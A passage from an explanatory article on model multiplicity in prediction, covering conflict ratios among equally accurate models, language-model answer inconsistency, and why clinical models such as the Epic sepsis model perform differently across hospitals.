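where H is the kind of model under consideration (decision trees, for example), g₀ is the most accurate model of that kind, and ε is a tolerance. If the best model is 90% accurate and the tolerance is one percentage point, R contains every model of that kind with an accuracy of at least 89%. Researchers call R the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

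The conflict ratio of a case x is the share of models in R that are in the minority on it:

c(x) = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

The conflict ratio is the smaller of n₁ and n₀ divided by their sum, where n₁ is the number of models that output "yes" and n₀ the number that output "no". If 130 of 200 equally accurate models recommend treating a patient and 70 do not, the ratio is 70/200, or 0.35. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. Frohnapfel et al. also summarise a whole dataset by the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds some level δ. When δ is 0, that share includes everyone for whom at least one model gives a different output from the rest.

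A ratio of 0.35 shows how much the output for this patient depends on the choice of model. Two models picked at random from the 200 would agree about her only 54% of the time, close to the 50% or so that an even split would give. The ratio is not a 35% chance that the output is wrong, because 35% of the models are wrong if she needs treatment and 65% are wrong if she does not.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) describes two ways to view a model. Testers can assess it as a fixed product, or they can treat it as one draw from a "multiverse of models", because the same development process would have produced a different model from a different sample of patients. The first view is enough for measuring how a hospital's installed model performs. Even if the hospital uses only that model, the second view matters to a patient near a treatment threshold,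 whose recommendation may depend on which patients happened to be in the development sample.

AUROC can miss this disagreement, according to the same paper, because models that rank patients identically may still put the same patient on different sides of the threshold. Uncertainty about the model also affects some metrics more than others. In one case study, it accounted for 12% of the variance in the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) but 78% in the calibration slope, which measures whether the estimates are too extreme or too moderate.

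### One ovarian tumour, 59,400 models

Barreñada and colleagues measured how far a woman's estimated risk of ovarian cancer depends on choices that she and her doctor do not see. All their models used the same six predictors: her age, the size of the tumour, the proportion of it that is solid, her level of the blood marker CA125, whether both ovaries have tumours, and whether the tumour has small projections with blood flow.

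The team then varied everything else. They built models in 33 ways, including logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees with various settings. They prepared the data in six ways, combining two measures of tumour size (diameter or volume) with three ways of handling missing CA125 values. The training patients came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö. These choices gave 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 recipes. For each of three sample sizes, the team trained every recipe on 100 random samples, producing 59,400 models per size. Every model estimated the risk for the same 100 real patients from Leuven.

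In the table, the range is the width of the central 95% of the estimates for one patient, averaged over the 100 patients. The minority share is the average conflict ratio when a risk of 10% or more counts as a recommendation for surgery.

| Training patients | Range, only the sample varies | Range, everything varies | Minority share, only the sample varies | Minority share, everything varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
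| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

The mean AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row, whether only the sample varied or everything did. The range of predicted risks for a single patient averaged 0.39, which is the difference between telling a woman that her risk is 5% and telling her that it is 44%. The range was around 0.05 for the patient whose predictions varied least, and covered nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1 for the patient whose predictions varied most.

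More data removes only the variation that comes from the sample. Different modelling methods still settle on different answers as the sample grows. A regression that fits risk as a straight line against age will settle on the best straight line, and a random forest will settle on something else. More data from Rome will make a model match the pattern among Rome's patients more exactly, but will not bring it closer to the pattern in Malmö. In the synthetic training data, which imitated each hospital's records, 50% of the tumours from Rome were malignant, compared with 37% from Leuven and 23% from Malmö.

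The researchers also varied one source at a time. With 10,000 training patients, changing only how the model was built gave an average range of 0.18. For logistic regression, changing only the hospital gave 0.11 and changing only the data preparation gave 0.09. The range across hospitals crossed the threshold for about a quarter of the patients, so the model from one hospital gave them a different recommendation from the other two. The 0.04 in the table applies to logistic regression, but retraining a random forest on fresh samples of 10,000 still moved a patient's estimate by 0.17 on average.

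These models were not all equally accurate. The mean AUROC hardly changed, but with 10,000 training patients, single models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. Some of the spread in a patient's estimated risk therefore comes from weaker models that a careful hospital would have rejected. The test patients were treated in Leuven, but two-thirds of the models came from other hospitals, and a doctor in Leuven would have reason to prefer a local model. Estimates also have more room to vary in this test set, where 49 of the 100 tumours were malignant, than they would for a rare disease.

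The study understates the spread by using the same six predictors in every model, since real developers vary them. The larger training sets had to be synthetic, but this probably matters little, since repeating the exercise with 400 real patients per sample gave the same average range of 0.46. The 0.39 figure is best read as the variation a patient would meet across the models that competent teams might publish. That variation would be smaller among models that passed a strict test of equal accuracy.

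### Changing only the random seed

Disagreement also arises between models trained in nearly the same way. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 neural networks on abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each combination of task and network design, they trained 50 models on the same images with the same settings, varying only the random starting values of the last layer.

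The team called a test image unstable if the 50 models did not all give the same output. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. One differing model was enough to make an image unstable, and two ultrasound models picked at random still agreed on about 89% of images. For the other 11%, a random number unrelated to the patient determined whether the output was benign or malignant.

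Picking the best of the 50 models did not work reliably, because models that did well on the validation images often did worse on the test images. The researchers' main statistical test could not separate the models either. In the 20 combinations of task and design used for this comparison, it found only two of 1,000 models to be worse than the best of their group.

That result partly reflects small test sets. The ultrasound test set has only 156 images, too few for the statistical test to distinguish an error rate of 7% from one of 17%. The researchers acknowledge that this method is conservative. They also used a more sensitive test that compares two models image by image, and it distinguished many more of them. For one design on abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the other models remained indistinguishable from the best on the test images. So "equally accurate" often means that there are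 too few cases to tell which model is better, and a hospital choosing between models usually has too few as well.

More accurate models disagreed less. When Lockfisch's team replaced a small network with one nearly four times as large, accuracy on retinal scans rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of stable images rose by about ten points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and the share of stable images hardly changed, but about 5% of the cases switched between stable and unstable. An upgrade that leaves the average unchanged can therefore change which patients get dependable output.

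### Estimating the ratio in practice

Nobody can list every accurate neural network, so developers have to estimate conflict ratios from a sample of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend a procedure that works for any kind of model. Developers find the most accurate model they can, then train many alternatives with different settings, random seeds and training data. They keep those whose accuracy falls within the tolerance, run them all on the new case, and count the conflicting predictions.

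An experiment with artificial data shows that the training data have to vary. The researchers placed points in three clusters. Every point in one outer cluster was labeled 0, every point in the other was labeled 1, and each label in the middle cluster was in effect a coin flip. Half the points lay in the middle, and their true conflict ratio was 0.5.

Ten thousand decision trees trained on the same 8,000 points mostly agreed about the middle cluster. Any fixed sample contains chance patterns, such as a patch where several coin flips came up 1, and trees trained on that sample tend to learn the same ones. Changing the settings or the seed does little to prevent this. When each tree was trained on an entirely new sample, the chance patterns differed and the estimated conflict ratios came close to the true values.

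Fresh samples are rarely available, but developers can imitate them by bootstrapping, or drawing cases at random from the existing data so that some appear more than once and others not at all. 200 trees trained on bootstrapped data did much better at finding conflicting predictions than the 10,000 trained on fixed data. In US census data on employment, every method of varying the data also found more conflict than leaving it fixed.

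A modest number of models may be enough to reveal most of the disagreement. This can be checked directly for small decision trees, because an algorithm can list the entire Rashomon set. On data about reoffending in the United States, the full set had more than two million trees, and at least one tree gave a different prediction from the others for 52% of people. In a sample of 500 trees from the recommended procedure, the figure was 48%.

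The experiments on artificial and census data used a tolerance of ten percentage points. For employment, the best tree was 77.6% accurate, so a tree with 68% accuracy counted as comparable. Few hospitals would regard those two as equally good, and a stricter tolerance would probably give lower conflict ratios. A ratio of zero may mean that the case is clear, or that the developers tried too few kinds of model. Lockfisch's team probably undercounted unstable images for the same reason, since all 50 models in each group learned from the same images.

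### Similar models that mostly agree

In other settings, equally accurate models disagree much less than they could. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. They used records of 17,542 releases to build 78 alternative scoring rules with similar accuracy, then applied the rules to 1,881 people released in 2019.

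Two rules picked at random gave the same output 91% of the time, and all 78 rules agreed for nearly 70% of people. They agreed this often even though the points they assigned to features such as education or past violence varied widely. The disagreements were concentrated among people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

Singh and Castillo also proved how low the agreement could have been. Suppose K models have an average error rate of e, so that on average μ = Ke of them are wrong about a person, and let δ here be the fractional part of μ. The average agreement between two models is then at least

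1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

If r of the K models are wrong about someone, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. The total across all people is largest when about the same number of models is wrong about each person. Closely related rules in the study were about 65% accurate on the people released in 2019. With 78 models and an error rate of 35%, the formula gives a minimum agreement of 54%, far below the observed 91%. At that minimum, everyone would be like the patient with a conflict ratio of 0.35.

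This is good evidence that most outputs need not be arbitrary even when many accurate models exist, but weaker evidence of how often outputs are arbitrary in general. The researchers required every rule to give a person a lower score for making progress in rehabilitation, and to have similar error rates across groups of age, sex and nationality. They note that these requirements narrow the set of rules and may raise agreement. The rules were also all trained on the same data, which tends to hide disagreement, at least in decision trees. The study measured how often the 78 rules disagreed, but did not check, for each person, whether some other acceptable rule would have reversed the output.

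For the people on whom the rules disagree, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest of the 78 scores, so that doubt favours the prisoner. Compared with a typical single rule, this policy cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Overall accuracy rose to 71%, mainly because most people do not reoffend. Choosing this policy means deciding who should bear the errors. In cancer screening, resolving doubt in the patient's favour might lead a hospital to use the highest estimate instead.

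### Testing two models against each other

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that wide disagreement between two models need not be permanent, because it can be used to show that at least one of them is wrong. Their method applies to models that output probabilities.

1. Collect the cases where model A's estimate exceeds model B's by more than some margin ε, and separately those where B's exceeds A's by more than ε.
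2. Take the larger group and find how often the outcome actually occurred in it.
3. The two models' average estimates for this group are more than ε apart, so the observed frequency must differ from at least one of them by more than ε/2.
4. Shift that model's estimates for the group by the size of its error, and start again.

Suppose A and B disagree in this way about 1,000 of 10,000 patients. A's estimates for these patients average 40% and B's average 20%, but 220 of them, or 22%, turn out to have the condition. A's average is 18 points too high, so its developers subtract 0.18 from each of these estimates. If the estimates all stay between 0 and 1, this reduces A's mean squared error over all 10,000 patients by 0.1 × 0.18², or about 0.003. Each round lowers one model's squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end. When it does, the two models differ by more than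 ε on only a small share of cases.

If two probability models have the same accuracy but disagree widely about many patients, someone with enough data can improve at least one of them, so such disagreement doesn't simply have to be accepted. Frohnapfel's team tre
 a case with high conflict between models as one that the models cannot reliably decide. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein would treat a large group of such cases as a reason to collect outcomes and correct the models.

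How much this helps depends on the number of cases. With 1,000 patients, the observed 22% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, small enough to clearly distinguish 20% from 40%. With 20 patients, the standard error would be about nine points, and the outcomes might not show which model was wrong. Both parties must also accept the same population as the test. Models from Rome and Malmö could each be accurate for their own patients, and only outcomes from Leuven would show which to correct for use there.

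The method can also leave small disagreements unresolved. If A estimates a woman's cancer risk at 9% and B estimates it at 11%, the difference is too small for the method to act on when its margin is five points, but a surgeon using a 10% threshold gets opposite recommendations. Even complete agreement would concern only the rate in a group. For example, two models that gave everyone a 60% risk would agree perfectly and match the observed rate in both of Imrey and Dawid's imaginary populations of offenders.

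### One language model, several answers

A single language model can also answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next, because it usually generates its answer by randomly sampling each word according to its probability.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency in 18 models. Its 544 prompts set tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, each built around one original question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once on a family and succeeding consistently ranged from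 8 to 80 percentage points.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, since four independent tries with a 97% chance of success each would all succeed 89% of the time. The result is still useful because it shows that the best models' failures were scattered, with all five succeeding at least once in every family. Asking such a model again may well correct a wrong answer, but users cannot assume that it would also correctly answer a slightly reworded version of a question it got right.

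These percentages don't carry over directly to medicine or law. The researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Answers to a question about a drug dose may be more or less stable than answers to one about coffee mugs. A doctor could get a rough conflict ratio for the dose question by asking it 20 times and counting the answers, but only the sampling of words would vary. The model's training would stay fixed, as it did for the 10,000 trees that all learned the same accidents, so 20 identical answers may reflect one mistake learned in training.

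### Agreement is not correctness

For yes-or-no outputs, the conflict ratio gives the minimum share of models that are wrong about a case. If 35% of the models are in the minority, at least 35% are wrong, because either the minority or the majority must be wrong. If the ratio is zero, the models all agree, but they may all be right or all be wrong.

Published error and disagreement rates can be used to calculate how often two models are both wrong. When two yes-or-no models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so if each has an error rate of e and they disagree on a share d of cases, both are wrong on a share e − d/2. In the study by Lockfisch and colleagues, the ultrasound models with the most unstable images had an average error rate of 11.5% and disagreed on 10.6% of images. Both models in a typical pair were therefore wrong on about 6% of images, and comparing one model's outputs with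 the other's would have revealed a little under half of its errors.

Comparing a typical pair of chest X-ray models of the same design would have revealed at most about one error in twelve. Such models disagreed less than 3% of the time, though even the best of them got 16% of the labels wrong, and both models in a typical pair were wrong on the same 15% or more of the labels. The Catalan scoring rules were similar. Two rules agreed 91% of the time and were each roughly 65% accurate, so both were wrong for nearly a third of the people.

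Models can make the same errors because they share a flaw. Networks trained on the same chest X-rays may all learn to detect the drain used to treat a collapsed lung instead of the collapse itself, and so miss patients who haven't been treated. If the training labels contain a systematic mistake, every accurate model will reproduce it. But shared errors can also occur when nothing is wrong with the models. Suppose 30% of the people with a certain record will reoffend, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other 70%. Every good model with a cut-off at 50% will predict that none of them will reoffend. The conflict ratio will be zero, but the prediction will be wrong for 30% of the group.

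Language models from different companies also fail on the same questions. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual skills such as counting, reading text in images and perceiving colour, eight models of different families and designs all failed 461 of the 2,876 questions (16%) on each of three tries. The models may have given different wrong answers, so disagreement might still have revealed some of these failures. Where the wrong answers did match, asking all eight models three times each would have produced 24 identical answers, with no disagreement to signal the error.

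## Why accuracy changes from one hospital to another

Models that share a flaw can agree on every case at the hospital where researchers built them, and the flaw may appear only when another hospital tries them. External validation tests a model on data from a setting other than the one its developers used. Local validation tests it on data from the site that will use it. Results often differ between sites, and moving a model to a new site usually reduces the accuracy of its probabilities more than the accuracy of its ranking of patients.

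### Prevalence and patient mix

The simplest reason is that a condition is more common in some hospitals than in others. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Specialist hospital | General hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 (20%) | 20 (2%) |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Patients without the condition | 800 | 980 |
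| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 180/260 = 69% | 18/116 = 16% |

The model is 90% accurate in both hospitals, but a flag is probably right in the specialist hospital and probably wrong in the general one. A flag multiplies the odds that a patient has the condition by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), which here is 9. The odds go from 1:4 to 9:4 in the specialist hospital and from 1:49 to 9:49 in the general one. When the model clears a patient, it is right more often in the general hospital (99.8% of the time) than in the specialist one (97.3%).

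This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the model is used at another hospital. They often change, because hospitals also differ in the patients they see. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of the patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

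AUROC also depends on how varied the patients are. Almost any model can tell a healthy 30-year-old from a critically ill 80-year-old, but two ill 80-year-olds are much harder to tell apart. When researchers tested 104 models for cardiovascular disease on new patients, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. The new patients came from clinical trials, which tend to recruit similar people, and Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of the fall to this similarity.

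The same effect can make a model look better than it is on the wards. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Its AUROC was 0.89 across 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure is higher largely because about two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis. A hospital with a larger share of such visits could report a higher AUROC for the same model, even if the model was no better for patients on its wards.

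### Measurement and definitions

A model's inputs can mean different things in different places. Scanners and laboratory kits vary by manufacturer, and clinicians vary in how they ask questions. In one dataset of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0% to 20% depending on which clinician assessed them. A later survey found that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, and that some had asked more thoroughly than others.

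Van Calster and colleagues add that better measurements at a new hospital can make a model perform worse. For example, a model trained on crude blood pressure readings learns to give them little weight. It will give precise readings the same low weight, even though they deserve more.

Hospitals also disagree about who has the condition. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, all seven agreed on only 52. Sepsis has several official definitions, and Dutta's team scored the same outputs for the same patients against three of them.

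| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting of hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

SEP-1 counts so many fewer visits as sepsis than Sepsis-3 does that at least 59% of Sepsis-3 visits do not count under SEP-1. An alert about one of those patients is correct under Sepsis-3 but a false alarm under SEP-1. Two hospitals with identical patients and software could therefore report different accuracy if they used different definitions.

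### Treatment, shortcuts and time

Doctors act on a model's outputs, and their actions change the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of a complication, and their doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. About 15 patients then have the complication instead of 30, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk twofold. If developers retrain the model on these outcomes, it may give similar patients too low a risk, and doctors who trust the new version may stop treating them.

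Treatment can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders makes the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and so makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility about their own results in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis rates at their four health systems did not change after the new model was introduced, which suggests the effect there was small.

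Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on something that accompanies the condition in the training data but is not a sign of it, such as a chest drain. Many shortcuts are specific to one site. One team trained a model on 17,587 X-rays to detect hip fractures, and it reached an AUROC of 0.78. When the team compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, body mass index, pain and whether they had recently fallen, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When the patients were also matched on the scanner used and how urgently the doctor had ordered the image, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

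Matching always makes the task harder, so some of the first drop is not evidence that the model uses shortcuts. The second drop is more worrying, because the make of a scanner should have no bearing on whether a bone is broken. A model that has learned which machine the hospital uses for suspected fractures will lose that advantage in a hospital with only one machine.

A model can become out of date even if it is always used in the same hospitals. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In 2001, at the start of a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average estimated risk was 5.6%, but 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, its average estimate was 7.6%, but 2.8% died, so its overestimate had grown from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. The patients had become older, which raised their estimated risk, while surgery and aftercare had improved.

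### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

EuroSCORE's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout that decade, with no steady decline. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it missed the growing overestimate. A simple formula describes errors of this kind:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + β · log(q/(1 − q))

Here q is the risk the model predicts, and p is how often the outcome occurs among the hospital's patients with that predicted risk. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. When β is 1, a negative α means the predicted risks are too high. A β below 1 means they are too extreme. Neither error changes how the model ranks patients by risk, as long as β is positive.

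A model can be poorly calibrated in a new country even when its AUROC barely changes, as happened with the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT). According to *Perioperative risk scores*, its developers used data on more than 16,000 patients in British hospitals to predict death within 30 days of an operation from six facts known beforehand. In 2019, a team in New Zealand tested it on 360,140 patients there. Libnanews reports that the AUROC was 0.906, almost the same as the 0.91 in the British validation data, but that the calibration was inadequate. In a later international study, *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality*, SORT had an AUROC of 0.90 among 22,631 patients and again overestimated their risk.

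A model can also stay well calibrated after a move. *Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) to predict 30-day postoperative mortality* reports an AUROC of 0.91 and good calibration among 17,965 patients at four Swedish hospitals. Nobody could have known from the British data alone that the model's probabilities would be accurate in Sweden but not in New Zealand.

Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, found the same problem among three hospitals belonging to one Japanese medical school. They used data from 35,702 operations to predict a group of serious complications within 30 days, including infection, a second operation and death. They trained each model on two hospitals and tested it on the third. The models that used data from during and just after the operation had AUROCs of 0.810 to 0.817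 across the pooled tests.

Overall, the stated risks were too high and too extreme, but the error depended on the hospital. For logistic regression, α was −0.222 when the researchers pooled the three tests and +0.582 at one hospital. By the formula above, a stated risk of 50% corresponds to an observed frequency of about 44% in the pooled data and about 64% at that hospital. (Probably few patients had stated risks that high, as only 10.9% had a complication.)

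The three hospitals' complication rates were all between 9.7% and 11.8%, so prevalence does not explain the difference. The hospitals differed more in their patients' ages, the types of surgery and the amount of fluid that patients received during it. Calibration worsened less over time than it did from one hospital to another. Models trained on operations from 2021 to 2023 at all three hospitals were almost perfectly calibrated for operations there in 2024 and early 2025. The researchers conclude that a hospital would have to recalibrate the models before using them, and hospitals outside this network might need larger corrections.

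Recalibration means estimating α and β from a hospital's own outcomes and using them to convert each stated risk into a corrected one. It is much easier than building a new model because it involves only two numbers, but it cannot correct a poor ranking of patients by risk.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of accuracy varying between hospitals is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

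In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay.

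Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh explains that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

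A later study covered nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common, and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined these nine results with two other studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Heterogeneity was 99.7%, meaning that almost none of the variation between the results was due to chance. But with more than 900,000 cases, even modest differences between hospitals would produce a figure close to 100%.

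Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different algorithm, and each hospital can train it further on its own records. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong's team tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the score at each one at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

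| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. At the same sensitivity, the first version's positive predictive value had been only 7% to 14%. But alert thresholds differed between sites, so a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three sites. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

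The table also shows that prevalence alone cannot predict how well a model will perform. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, which should have made Michigan's alerts more reliable. But they were less reliable, because 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis triggered a false alarm, compared with 4% at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had had Michigan's false alarm rate, only about 6% of its alerts would have been correct.

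Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital than sepsis that develops on the wards. Michigan and Oregon contributed only specialist referral centres, whose patients stay longer and have more complicated illnesses. Patient mix probably also raised the AUROC at Emory and MetroHealth, where half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less.

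The hospitals also differed in how many patients these figures leave out. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients, who got no usable warning from the model, made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

All four hospitals had trained the model on their own past patients before using it, and its accuracy still differed widely between them. The study therefore can't show how the model performs without local training. Training can adapt a model to a hospital's records, but differences in accuracy can remain because some hospitals' patients are harder to diagnose.

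### One patient or one alert

These figures count each hospital stay as one case, but a nurse has to respond to each alert when it appears. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested the second version, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals.

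The researchers first used one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours beforehand. For everyone else, it was the highest in the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, and 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The researchers then checked at hourly intervals whether sepsis followed a score within eight hours. Measured this way, the average AUROC was 0.62, and only about 4% of alerts were correct.

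The first method makes the model look more accurate than it is because it ignores false alarms early in the stays of patients who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. When the researchers simulated silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to reduce the number of alerts, the AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later, correct alert.

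Other teams found smaller drops. Wong's team obtained AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for predicting sepsis within 12 hours of each score, and Dutta's team obtained 0.84 for predicting it within eight hours. Both teams tested locally trained versions, which may have improved accuracy, but they also calculated the figures differently from Tuttle's team. The studies agree more closely on how often an alert is wrong. At the four sites in Wong's study, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

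### What a new hospital should expect

A hospital considering a sepsis model usually reads about its average performance elsewhere. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, reviewed 34 studies of such models and calculated an average AUROC of 0.913. The 95% confidence interval was 0.887 to 0.933, but the 95% prediction interval was 0.660 to 0.983.

The confidence interval shows how precisely the studies determine the average. The prediction interval is the range in which the AUROC of a comparable model in a new setting would probably fall. After converting each AUROC to log-odds, reviewers calculate them as

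μ ± t · SE and μ ± t · √(τ² + SE²)

where μ is the average, SE is its standard error, t is a multiplier close to 2 and τ is the standard deviation of the true results between settings. More studies reduce SE but leave τ as it is. On the log-odds scale, the prediction interval in this review is about six times as wide as the confidence interval. A new hospital could get an excellent model or one about as weak as Epic's first version.

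Even that range may be optimistic. Most of the studies were retrospective, many reused the same public datasets, and when a study reported several models, the reviewers often took the best one. But the 34 studies tested many different models, so the range partly reflects differences between products. The accuracy of some products varies less between sites. The SepsisWatch model, for example, had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.96 across four sites of one health system.

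A single model's accuracy can still vary a great deal between hospitals. Researchers tested one model that predicts death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Van Calster and colleagues report that in a new group, its AUROC would probably lie between 0.63 and 0.87, and the ratio of actual to predicted deaths between 0.23 and 1.89. If the model predicted 100 deaths at a new hospital, the actual number could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 189.

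### Why no model is ever simply "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that nobody should call a prediction model "validated" or "externally valid". Patients and measurements differ between places, and both change over time, so one external validation only shows how a model performed in one place during one period. They also say that common pass marks, such as an AUROC above 0.7 or 0.8, have no scientific basis.

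They consider the objection that a model may have done well in recent tests at dozens of varied locations. They agree that this would be reassuring, but say it would not guarantee good results at the next hospital or in later years. Taken literally, that is a standard no empirical claim could meet. It is still useful in practice because it leads people to ask where and when a model was tested, and how much the results varied.

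Van Calster's team recommend that a hospital test a model locally before adopting it, then consider monitoring it and updating it when its calibration worsens. A stronger proposal is to replace one-off external validation with recurring local validation, with every hospital repeating the test at intervals for as long as it uses the model. This would catch problems such as EuroSCORE's drift, which no test in 2001 could have revealed. But a hospital choosing between products needs evidence before it has any local results, and tests at other hospitals are the best available. Van Calster's team want more external validation as well as local testing, which seems the better policy.

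There is good evidence that updating a model locally can work. In *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*, van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues (2024) built a model of infections after surgery at one Dutch hospital, then tested it at another Dutch hospital and a Belgian one. Retraining it on each hospital's own records improved its ranking of patients by risk, its calibration and its usefulness for decisions. But each hospital had more than 10,000 past operations to train on, and many hospitals have far fewer.

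### Hospitals with too few cases

A rule of thumb is to test a model on at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome (or without it, if that group is smaller). At MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 1.8%, 100 cases would require about 5,600 encounters. MetroHealth had that many in about three weeks, but a small rural hospital might need years, and by then the first cases would be out of date.

Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, measured the shortage in a Tennessee hospital network that uses a model to predict unplanned readmission or death within 30 days of discharge. They used published guidelines to calculate how many cases each hospital would need to recalibrate the model.

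| | Cases needed | Cases available |
|---|---|---|
| Urban academic centre | 14,224 | 42,303 |
| Smaller hospital 1 | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Smaller hospital 2 | 15,299 | 905 |

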